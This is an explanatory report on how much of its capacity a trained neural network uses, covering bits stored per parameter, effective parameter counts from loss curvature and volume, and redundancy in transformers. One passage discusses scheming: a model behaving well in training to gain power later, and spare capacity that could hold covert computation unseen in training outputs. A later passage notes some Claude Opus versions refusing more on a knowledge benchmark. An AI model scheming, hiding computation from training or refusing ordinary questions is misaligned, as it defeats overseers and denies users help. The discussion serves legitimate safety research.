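# How much of its capacity a trained neural network uses: effective size, compressibility and room to spare

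## What does it mean for a network to have unused capacity?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its designers choose how many weights it has and how many binary digits (bits) the computer uses to store each one. Multiplying the two gives the nominal capacity, the most the network could hold in theory. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. A trained network may use only part of this capacity, and there is more than one way to measure how much it uses.

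A small network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 16,000 bits. If we train it to give the correct yes/no answers to ten inputs, and a coin toss decided each correct answer, it has only 10 bits to learn. Nearly all of its capacity is therefore surplus, but the trained network probably has no empty part. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, so all 1,000 can end up nonzero and affect every answer.

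The simplest version of this network shows more clearly where the surplus went. It multiplies each of an input's 1,000 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above zero. Suppose the ten inputs, as vectors, are at right angles to one another, so that getting one answer right doesn't make the others more likely to be right. Random weights then get each answer right with probability 1/2 and all ten with probability 1/1,024, so about one random setting in a thousand solves the task without training. Two engineers with the same random-number generator could share a solution by sending only the number of the first draw that works, which takes about ten bits. The surplus is in the many other settings of the weights as a whole that would have worked just as well.

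*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that image classifiers fitted their training set perfectly even after researchers replaced every label with a random one. The training settings were unchanged, and the networks did no better than guessing on new images. An image classifier that does well when trained on true labels therefore also has enough capacity to memorize an arbitrary label for every training image.

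### Loss and code length

The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

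Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. It doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss. Most training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not the weight affects the loss.

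The logarithm in the loss has a concrete meaning. An outcome with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits to transmit: 1 bit for a coin toss, 3 bits for something with a one-in-eight chance, about a seventieth of a bit for something 99% certain. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how a method called arithmetic coding gets almost exactly this price. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. Cut it into one piece per possible token, each as wide as that token's probability, keep the piece for the token that came, and cut that piece up in the same way for the next token. At the end of the text the remaining interval is as wide as all the probabilities multiplied together, and it takes about −log₂ of that width in binary digits to name a number inside it. A receiver with the same model can run the steps again and recover the text. For a sequence of *n*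 tokens the code length is approximately

Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

which, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, is the model's cross-entropy on the sequence, in other words its loss. A lower loss and a shorter code are the same thing. Small differences also add up: a fall of 0.01 nats per token shortens the code for a trillion tokens by 14.4 billion bits, or 1.8 gigabytes.

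But the receiver also needs the model, which is large. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. When they included the weights, at two bytes each, the total came to 1,408.9%. That total is fair only if each weight needs all 16 bits, and ordinary file compression is a poor test of whether it does. The program gzip reduced the weights of a 38-million-parameter network to only 92.2% of their original size. It would also do badly on the ten-label network, because that network's thousand numbers look random and gzip would not find the ten-bit description.

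### Transformers, and how to shrink them

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. If *h* is the residual stream, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP, then layer *l* does this:

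*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Quantization and pruning are two common ways to make a trained network smaller. Quantization lowers the precision of the weights, from 16 or 32 bits to 8, 4 or even 2. Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to performance. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for people who run models on small hardware, reports that using both can make a model substantially smaller with little loss of accuracy. This is everyday evidence that trained networks don't use all their capacity.

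### Four senses of "used"

In the most literal sense, a network's capacity is the number of bits of information its weights can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They calculated how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the trained model than without it, and took the largest saving they could get by varying the amount of data as the model's storage capacity. This averaged 3.51 bits per weight for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, far below the number of bits each weight occupies, and doubling the precision added only about a third of a bit per weight.

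"Used" can also refer to directions in weight space, where each possible setting of the weights is a point and each weight is a dimension. From the point where training stopped, a step in some directions raises the loss, while a step in others, the free directions, leaves it unchanged. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the number of free directions from the nominal parameter count to get an effective one. Transformers have some free directions by construction. Two of the matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. In the ten-label network, if the total has to equal an exact value for each input, rather than just land on the right side of zero, there are ten equations in 1,000 unknowns. These fix ten directions and leave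 990 free. The raw number of weights can be a bad guide to how complicated a network is, as *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) also concluded.

Then there are the activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output, including the contents of the residual stream. Record the stream's vector for many different inputs and the vectors may spread over all of its dimensions, or they may lie close to a much smaller subspace. In large models, Elhage and colleagues found the token vectors that enter the stream concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them for the layers to write to. They still expected the space to be in very high demand. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and there is one in every layer. (Dimensions are not a hard limit on content either, because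 of superposition, the use of slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.)

Finally, a network may have unused capacity in the computation it carries out on an input. A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, and some of those layers may do little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of each layer's contribution to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B with the size of the stream itself. The ratio drops sharply around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. When they skipped a layer in the second half while the model processed the earlier part of a text, the computations on the later part barely changed. But the second-half layers matter about as much as the early layers for predicting the very next token, and seem mainly to refine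 that prediction.

A network can use all of its capacity in one of these senses and almost none in another. A lookup table with 1,000 entries of 16 bits each, trained to return an arbitrary 16-bit number for each of 1,000 keys, uses all 16,000 bits of its storage, and changing any entry makes an answer wrong. But it does almost no computation, because each query reads a single entry and does no arithmetic. A layer that must copy a vector of 1,000 numbers unchanged uses a matrix of a million weights, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every weight matters, because changing any of them spoils the copy for some input, and the activations fill all 1,000 dimensions. But the matrix stores very little information, because "ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere" specifies all million weights.

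Engineers have begun to exploit the difference between storage and computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached a lookup table, indexed by the last few tokens, to a transformer with about 3 billion parameters. As they expanded the table to roughly 13 billion additional parameters, the loss kept falling, although the computation per token stayed the same. In another experiment, they held both the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed while moving parameters into the table from the model's "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few run on any one token. The loss was lowest with about 20–25% of the inactive parameters in the table. It rose when the table took a larger share, because stored patterns can't replace computation that depends on context.

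### Spare capacity

A network's spare capacity is the capacity it could use for new content while keeping its loss on the original task within a stated tolerance. An estimate of spare capacity means little unless it specifies the tolerance and the new content.

Tolerances vary widely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, quantized language models from the Pythia family until the loss rose by 0.5, which is roughly where it began to climb steeply. If the unit is nats per token, as is usual, a rise of 0.5 means the probability of the correct token falls by about 40% on average (in the geometric mean). Much smaller changes matter when training a model. Cheng and colleagues counted an improvement of 0.0139 as a clear gain, which came from the best split between table and experts in the larger of the two models they tested. A network with plenty of room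 at a tolerance of 0.5 might therefore have very little at 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the choice of cutoff an open problem. They suggest basing it on the question being asked, for example by using the variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

How much spare capacity a network has depends just as much on what you want to add. The ten-label network could learn 990 more arbitrary labels without getting any of the first ten wrong, as long as the new inputs are also at right angles to all the others. But it has no spare capacity for answering yes when exactly one of two particular input numbers is switched on, because no weighted sum can do that, however many directions are free.

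The case of large models is less clear-cut, but how much they can store still depends on the content. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, alongside Morris and colleagues' figure of about 3.6. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels in small transformers.

A network's failure to store data is weak evidence that it is full, because the result also depends on how it was trained. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), researchers added a small set of trainable weights to existing language models and trained those weights to memorise random sequences. With the largest dataset, several of the models showed no measurable storage after 16,000 steps, although smaller datasets had shown that there was room. Training had captured the general statistics of the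 random tokens, but had not yet captured any single sequence well enough for it to count as stored.

Unused capacity also matters in the debate on scheming, the possibility that an AI model behaves well in training only in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that such a model has to do extra reasoning. If capacity is scarce, training should remove computation that does not lower the loss, because the weights, dimensions and layers it uses could be doing something useful. If there is ample room, the computation may stay, since gradient descent adjusts a weight only when moving it changes the loss. Carlsmith calls this leeway "slack", and thinks that with enough of it the burden of the extra reasoning could be negligible. This report uses "covert computation" for any computation that serves an end other than the trained task and does not show in the model's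 outputs during training. Covert computation would need several kinds of room at once. For example, reasoning that takes ten layers in a row could not run in a model with no layers to spare, even if the weights had billions of unused bits.

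## How many bits can one parameter store?

Morris and colleagues had their networks memorise random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. All tokens were equally likely, so each one contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

The stored information is this known size minus the code length of the data under the trained model. For *N* sequences of *S* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*:

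stored bits = *N* · *S* · log₂ *V* − Σ −log₂ *p*(token).

Without the trained model, a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits to encode, at 11 bits per token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the code is only 64 bits long, which is 640 bits shorter. The code is no shorter if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2,048.

Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger datasets. A network stores all of a small dataset, so at first the total number of bits stored rises with the amount of data. The total then levels off, and adding more sequences only lowers the average number of bits stored per sequence. In one check, they used a network with about 660,000 parameters, kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied their length. At 32 tokens per sequence, the network stored all 1.44 million bits of the data. At 64 tokens it stored 2.29 million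 of 2.88 million bits, and at 256 tokens it stored 2.44 million of 11.5 million.

Filling a network to capacity takes a lot of training. Each run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so each sequence came up about 50,000 times in a dataset of 40,000 but only about 250 times in a dataset of 8 million. One network trained on 8 million sequences had stored little more than half of what it could when the run ended, and Morris and colleagues expected the total to keep rising with more training. Because the largest dataset can therefore give too low a figure, they used the highest result across all dataset sizes.

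The averages of 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights come from a table of 16 network shapes, with one to eight layers and widths from 32 to 256. The 16-bit results range from 2.86 to 3.94. The largest network has 6.86 million parameters and stored 3.65 bits in each, for a total of 25.1 million bits, which is enough for about 35,000 complete sequences. A straight line through the results has a slope of 3.64, which is where the usual figure of "about 3.6" comes from. Work going back to 1965 puts the limit for single-layer networks at 2 bits per parameter. At that limit, the network from the last section that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs could fit roughly 2,000 coin-toss labels if its inputs were random.

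Doubling the precision probably adds only a third of a bit because the extra digits are hard to use for storage. The two number formats have the same range, so all 16 extra bits go into finer digits, and changing those digits moves a weight by less than 1%. To store anything there, a network's outputs would have to depend noticeably on shifts that small. Training would also have to set the digits accurately, but it calculates each step from a random batch, which constantly adds noise to the weights. This explanation has not been tested. Morris and colleagues conclude only that most of the extra bits do not go to raw storage.

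### Facts instead of noise

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts, rather than random strings, a network can hold. They used invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer drawn at random from fixed lists. Specifying one of 300 universities takes 8.2 bits, and one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16. The other attributes and a pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. Names add about 7 bits per person when a million people have names drawn from 160 million possibilities.

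A program turned the facts into short biographies, picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the order every time, so the networks rarely saw the same text twice. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on the tokens that carry a fact, so that learning the usual sentence wording would not count as knowledge about people.

When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters and for many combinations of depth and width. Networks that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything. The facts about the million people above amount to about 55 million bits, so a network of about 30 million parameters would be enough. When each fact came up only 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per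 parameter.

The networks could also use the facts to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions such as "What is the birthday of…?" about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The networks answered most of these correctly, and accuracy dropped noticeably only in networks right at the limit of their capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits, and the networks lost almost no knowledge, even when they already held 2 bits per parameter. So half the bits in each weight weren't needed to store the facts, which is consistent with the small gain from 32-bit weights in the noise experiment. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the amount of knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight could in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, but when rounding happens after training, the network can't rearrange what it has stored. Allen-Zhu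 and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

It is less clear where in the network the facts are stored. With 1,000 exposures, networks without MLP layers stored about as much per parameter as the others, so attention layers can store facts too. Removing the last layer of a nearly full network could destroy far more than that layer's share of the knowledge, so no particular layer of such a network can be called full or empty.

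Real training text mixes useful facts with other material, which can greatly reduce how many of those facts a network stores. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the tokens described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. The networks still saw each useful fact 100 times, but storage of those facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. The networks had learned almost nothing about the people in the large pool, so the extra text slowed the learning of the useful facts without using up the space. With 1,000 exposures, storage fell by only a factor of 1.3. Starting each useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold even at 100 exposures. A network that has stored few facts may therefore have plenty of room left.

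The two experiments differ in several ways, so the gap between 2 bits for facts and 3.6 for noise has no single explanation. Near the capacity limit, training repeated each random string tens of thousands of times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also didn't count what the networks stored about the wording of the facts, whereas the measurement on random strings includes every token.

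### Labels and ambiguous contexts

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got a much lower figure. Each example had four random tokens as input and one of 115 labels chosen at random, which carries 6.8 bits. The networks were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and stored 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

The experiment can't show whether labels are harder to store than strings, because the training settings differed too. These networks were trained with a weight decay of 1.0, fifty times the strongest that Allen-Zhu and Li used on their biographies, and with dropout, which switches off a random fifth of certain activations at each training step. Both work against memorisation, dropout because it penalises reliance on any one activation. The figure of 0.785 therefore describes these networks under these training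 settings.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, isolated the effect of how many tokens could come next. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the next word might be "mat", "floor" or "couch". They show that a context with *k* equally likely continuations takes about *k* times as much capacity as one with a single continuation.

The derivation looks at the last matrix of a language model, which turns a vector of *h* numbers into scores for *d* possible tokens. Give each of *n* contexts a random vector *eᵢ* of length 1 and a target *zᵢ*, a list of *d* scores that are high for its *k* continuations and low for all other tokens. A simple way to store all the pairs is to add them up in a single matrix:

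*W* = *z*₁*e*₁ᵀ + *z*₂*e*₂ᵀ + … + *zₙeₙ*ᵀ.

Multiplying *W* by *eᵢ* gives *zᵢ* plus interference from every other context whose vector overlaps slightly with *eᵢ*. The variance of this interference is about *nk*/(*hd*), because each of the *n* contexts raises *k* scores. The network can read out the right tokens only while the interference is small compared with the signal, so the number of contexts *W* can store is proportional to *hd*/*k*, where *hd* is the number of weights in *W*. Zucchet and colleagues also prove an upper limit for any matrix in this position, which matches this estimate to within logarithmic factors.

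But the number of bits per parameter may hardly change. With a vocabulary of 50,000, naming one token takes 15.6 bits and naming a set of ten takes about 134, or 8.6 times as many. Most of the extra capacity goes to storing this extra information. Ambiguity does reduce the benefit of storing a context. Knowing the only possible continuation saves 15.6 bits every time the context comes up, while knowing the ten possible ones saves 12.3 and takes almost nine times as much storage. A network short of room therefore does better by storing the predictable contexts first.

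The *k*-fold rule is a result about one matrix with random inputs, and the evidence for whole transformers is less direct. Zucchet and colleagues trained a 4-million-parameter transformer on text generated from known word statistics. Among contexts that appeared equally often, its predictions were less accurate in the more ambiguous ones. They found the same pattern when they compared 1-billion- and 13-billion-parameter language models from the same family. Neither test measures how much capacity an ambiguous context takes up, and ambiguous contexts are also slower to learn.

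### Do models generalise only once they are full?

Morris and colleagues also conclude that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise. They trained networks on 64-token pieces of ordinary web text. A network can predict text well without having memorised it, so they counted a piece as memorised only to the extent that the network encoded it in fewer bits than a stronger reference model did. As they increased the amount of text, the memorised total rose to about the capacity measured with random strings, then fell as general patterns replaced details of individual pieces. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached this capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network without room to store each piece separately has to share information between pieces, and that this sharing is generalisation.

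A network with room to memorise its training data does not always do so before it learns to solve new problems. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested this on division modulo a prime number, where the answers follow a rule but a network can also learn them as a table. For the prime 113, the training half of the table has 6,328 entries and contains about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network with about 55,000 parameters could hold it. Networks somewhat larger than that got new problems right as soon as they got the training problems right.

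The study's explanation is speed. To see how long pure memorisation takes, it gave the networks random labels with the same number of bits. The time depended almost entirely on the fraction *f* of the network's capacity that the data would fill, and was roughly

12 · exp(11.1 · *f*) epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through the data. If the data would fill half of the capacity, memorising takes about 3,100 epochs. If they would fill a tenth, it takes 37. The time needed to learn the rule also falls as networks get larger, but less steeply. In a network with only modest room to spare, the rule therefore arrives first. In a much larger one the table arrives first and the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Across ten primes, the size at which grokking set in closely followed the size at which the two times crossed, although the crossing point overestimated it by about 48%.

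Neither kind of network had to be full to generalise. The larger ones switched from memorising the table to using the rule with most of their capacity free, and strong weight decay may have helped cause the switch. The account by Morris and colleagues may still be right for their own experiments, where networks had time to memorise whatever fitted. These results come from tiny networks trained on a single type of arithmetic, so they don't show how a large language model learns. But they are enough to refute the general claim, and they mean we can't infer that a model's storage is full from the fact that it generalises well.

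### Estimating the size of closed models

If storing facts takes parameters, then how much a model knows should tell us something about its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, uses this to estimate the size of models whose makers don't publish it. It asks 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as what year a little-known museum opened. Reasoning helps little with a question like that, because even someone who can guess the right era still needs about 9 bits to pin down the year.

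The bits-per-parameter figures motivate the estimates, but the estimates themselves come from a line fitted to 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the share of correct answers, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number used on each token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose networks with 32 experts per layer lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage per parameter while using about 9% of their parameters at a time.

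Reading the line backwards gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval may be too narrow, since only two points on the line lie above 1 trillion. An earlier version deducted points for wrong answers, and Sturb and LawrenceC, in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), pointed out that the estimates depended strongly on such choices. The benchmark's author, bojieli, replied on the forum that, for example, with a full point off for each wrong answer and only expert-based models on the line, GPT-5.5 came out at 7.8 trillion parameters if a grade's score could not go below zero, and at 2.6 trillion if it could. bojieli conceded that the original should have reported a range rather than a single number. The current version no longer deducts points for wrong answers.

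Refusals are another problem, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. The benchmark's explanation is that the later versions refuse more often.

Among models of the same size, those released in 2026 recalled hardly more of the benchmark's obscure facts than those released in 2023, although scores on reasoning tests rose a great deal over the same period. This would be expected if models were reaching a fixed limit on how many facts each parameter can store. It would also be expected if obscure facts appear too rarely in the training text for models to learn them. The second explanation fits the benchmark's finding that models more often recall facts whose subjects get more attention online, but the scores don't show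 which explanation is right.

### What the figure measures

Small transformers reach a ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter after very long training on noise. The true limit could be higher, since gradient descent may miss weight settings that store more, so Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They also warn that it may not hold for other datasets, architectures or training methods.

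At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. The model can't have stored all of that text word for word, but it may have stored some of it, because models memorise some passages more than others. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter network on more English text than it could hold, and it could still reproduce a whole Japanese passage from its first token. The network memorised passages with rare words most.

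None of this shows how many of the 28.8 billion bits the model uses. Grammar, common facts and skills also take up space in the weights, but the memorisation measure for text leaves out whatever the reference model predicts equally well. The same problem applies to the division networks. Their training table contains 43,000 bits, while the rule behind it fits on one line. Knowing how much noise such a network could have stored doesn't show how many bits its weights use for the rule.

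## How many of its parameters does a trained network effectively use?

In the exact-value version of the ten-label network, the data either fixed each direction in weight space or left it completely free. In real networks, the loss usually rises steeply in a few directions, gently in others and hardly at all in the rest, so any effective parameter count needs a rule for how much each direction contributes.

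### Counting steep directions

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue *e* that belongs to each one is the curvature in that direction. At a minimum, a step of length *t* raises the loss by about ½*et*². In 1992 David MacKay proposed counting a network's well-determined parameters by adding up

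*e* / (*e* + *z*)

over all the eigenvalues, where *z* is a positive constant. A direction with much more curvature than *z* adds almost 1 to the count, and a direction with much less adds almost nothing. Suppose a network has four weights and its Hessian has the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.01. With *z* = 1 the four terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.5 and 0.01, so the network has about 2.4 effective parameters out of 4. With *z* = 0.001 it has 3.9, and with *z* = 100 it has 0.6.

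In MacKay's Bayesian setting, our uncertainty about the weights before seeing any data has a variance of 1/*z* along each direction. The data reduce this variance to 1/(*e* + *z*), which removes a fraction *e*/(*e* + *z*) of it. The count is the sum of these fractions over all directions, so it measures how much of the initial uncertainty the data have removed. Training an ordinary network by gradient descent doesn't require specifying an initial uncertainty, so the choice of *z* is then partly arbitrary.

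*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* applied MacKay's count to image classifiers of different widths. As the networks got wider, their loss on new images fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training images almost perfectly, the count closely followed this loss. The widest networks had a lower count than somewhat narrower ones, despite having more parameters.

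The count also depends on how we parameterize the network. If we replace a weight *w* by 2*v*, the network computes the same function, but the curvature with respect to *v* is four times as large. A direction that had *e* = 1 now has *e* = 4, so at *z* = 1 it adds 0.8 to the count instead of 0.5. For this reason the study compared only networks with the same kind of parameterization.

How much the choice of *z* matters depends on the spectrum, the full list of eigenvalues. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed the spectrum for small networks and found that most eigenvalues were close to zero, with a few large outliers. When they trained networks to sort points into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of clusters exactly, although each network had at least about 4,000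 parameters. They also found that adding parameters while keeping the data fixed only added eigenvalues near zero.

They explain this by writing the Hessian of a well-trained network as approximately a sum of one matrix per training example. If the network has a single output, each matrix has curvature in only one direction. A network with 5,000 parameters and 1,000 training examples must therefore have at least 4,000 nearly flat directions, and more if the examples resemble one another. If a wide gap separates the large eigenvalues from the rest, any *z* inside the gap gives nearly the same count, but without a gap the count depends on the choice of *z*.

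### From curvature to volume

Curvature can miss a constraint when the loss doesn't rise like a parabola around its minimum. Take a network with two weights and the loss (*u* + *v*)². Changing either weight alone raises the loss, but raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the data impose only one constraint on the two weights. The Hessian has eigenvalues of 4 and 0, which correctly indicates one constraint. The loss (*u* + *v*)⁴ imposes the same constraint but has no curvature at its minimum, so MacKay's count is 0 for every *z*, even though the loss still rises when *u* + *v* moves away from zero.

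A measure based on volume works for both. For (*u* + *v*)², the weight settings with a loss below some tolerance *ε* form a strip along the line *u* = −*v*. The strip's width is proportional to the square root of *ε*, so making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the strip 10 times narrower. For (*u* + *v*)⁴, the width is proportional to the fourth root of *ε*, so the same change makes the strip only about 3.2 times narrower. These exponents, ½ and ¼, are the two networks' local learning coefficients (LLCs).

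In general, the volume of low-loss weights around a trained solution follows

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* · *ε*^*λ* · (log 1/*ε*)^(*m*−1)

as *ε* approaches zero. The exponent *λ* is the LLC, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. This law is a central result of singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

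If the loss rises as a parabola in every direction from the minimum, the data pin down all *d* parameters and the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. It extends √(2*ε*/*e*) from the minimum along a direction with curvature *e*. Multiplying *d* such lengths gives a volume proportional to *ε*^(*d*/2), so the LLC is *d*/2. The curvatures affect only the constant *c*. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 therefore adds ½ to the LLC, as does one with a curvature of 100, while a free direction adds nothing. In this case, the number of parameters that the data pin down is twice the LLC.

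Taking the tolerance to zero causes trouble in practice, because few directions in a trained network are exactly flat. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure the exponent at a chosen tolerance and define the effective parameter count as twice that value. They give the case of a single weight whose loss is a small quadratic term plus a quartic one, for example 0.01*w*² + *w*⁴. Both terms equal 0.0001 at *w* = 0.1. At tolerances much larger than this, the quartic term dominates and the weight counts as half a parameter. At much smaller tolerances, the quadratic term dominates and the weight counts as a whole parameter. We still have to choose the tolerance, just as we had to choose *z*.

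They also replace the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. Two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same training loss, so a count based on the training loss would leave out changes that turn one into the other. Requiring the outputs to stay the same is stricter, so it gives an equal or higher count.

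### How parameters become redundant

Every transformer's architecture gives it some free directions, and training can add more. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three ways this happens, mostly using plain stacks of fully connected layers.

Suppose two neurons in a layer always output the same number on the training data. The weight a neuron in the next layer gives to one can be lowered, and its weight on the other raised by the same amount, without changing its total input. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, this can be done independently for each, so there are 1,000 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the network's output on the training data. The same holds for any fixed linear relation among the activations of a layer.

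Weights can also be redundant because later layers don't respond to some combination of a layer's outputs. The weights that produce this combination can then change without much effect. The loss has no curvature in these directions, but it may still rise with a power of the step size higher than the square, so the weights can't always change without raising the loss.

Neurons that switch on and off together are another cause. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A group of ReLU neurons that are on for exactly the same inputs acts like an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the weights before and after the group can trade factors, as the two matrices in an attention head can. Ten such neurons can have up to 100 free directions, compared with only 10 if each switches on its own pattern, where the one freedom per neuron is to scale its incoming weights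 up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, or the reverse. Similarly, two 128-dimensional attention heads in the same layer gain 2 × 128² = 32,768 free directions if they always attend to the same positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect coincidences like these to be only approximate in real networks. Approximate coincidences still lower the effective parameter count if the tolerance is coarse enough. They don't regard the list as complete.

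These directions are free only on the training data. If the two matching neurons give different outputs on some new kind of input, the network's output depends on how the weights are split between them, which the training data did not determine. Weight decay limits this effect by shrinking the weights applied to directions in which the training activations never vary.

### Simple versus short

A network can also have a low effective count because its computation is robust to errors. Daniel Murfet, who led the research behind Urdshals and colleagues' paper, makes this argument in *Simple versus Short*, using computer programs in place of networks. A machine might read its program from a tape and misread one particular symbol with a small probability *p*, independently each time. If one misreading spoils the answer, the answer is wrong with probability about *p*. A program that repeats the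 calculation three times and takes a majority vote is wrong only if at least two of the runs fail, which has probability about 3*p*². For *p* = 1%, that is about 0.03%.

We can treat *p* as an adjustable parameter, like a weight. The loss near *p* = 0 is much flatter for the program with the majority vote, so more of the settings around that program have a low loss and the symbol adds less to the LLC. In the LLC's sense, a program is simple if a large volume of settings around it works about equally well, so two programs with the same number of symbols that predict the data equally well can differ in simplicity. Bayesian learning favours the program that corrects errors, even though it takes longer to run.

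Murfet derives this for Bayesian learning over programs with noisy symbols, and it isn't known whether neural network training has the same preference. The essay suggests a possible example in backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when researchers remove another head.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a two-weight example of such a backup. A network outputs *a* + *b* − *ab*, and training has set both weights to 1, so the output is 1. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The Hessian is zero at the trained weights, and anyone testing the weights one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. In the language model Pythia-1B, the eight attention heads of the first layer show a similar pattern on a bracket-matching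 task. Removing all eight at once does far more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately.

Even when a network's effective parameter count is low, some of the remaining parameters may be serving as backups rather than sitting idle. Repurposing them would remove that protection, even if the loss stayed the same at first.

### From volume to bits

The LLC also leads to a code length. Urdshals and colleagues consider a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model. Specifying a suitable model takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of all weight settings that would do equally well. In the first version of the ten-label network, about one in 1,024 random settings worked, so specifying one took about ten bits.

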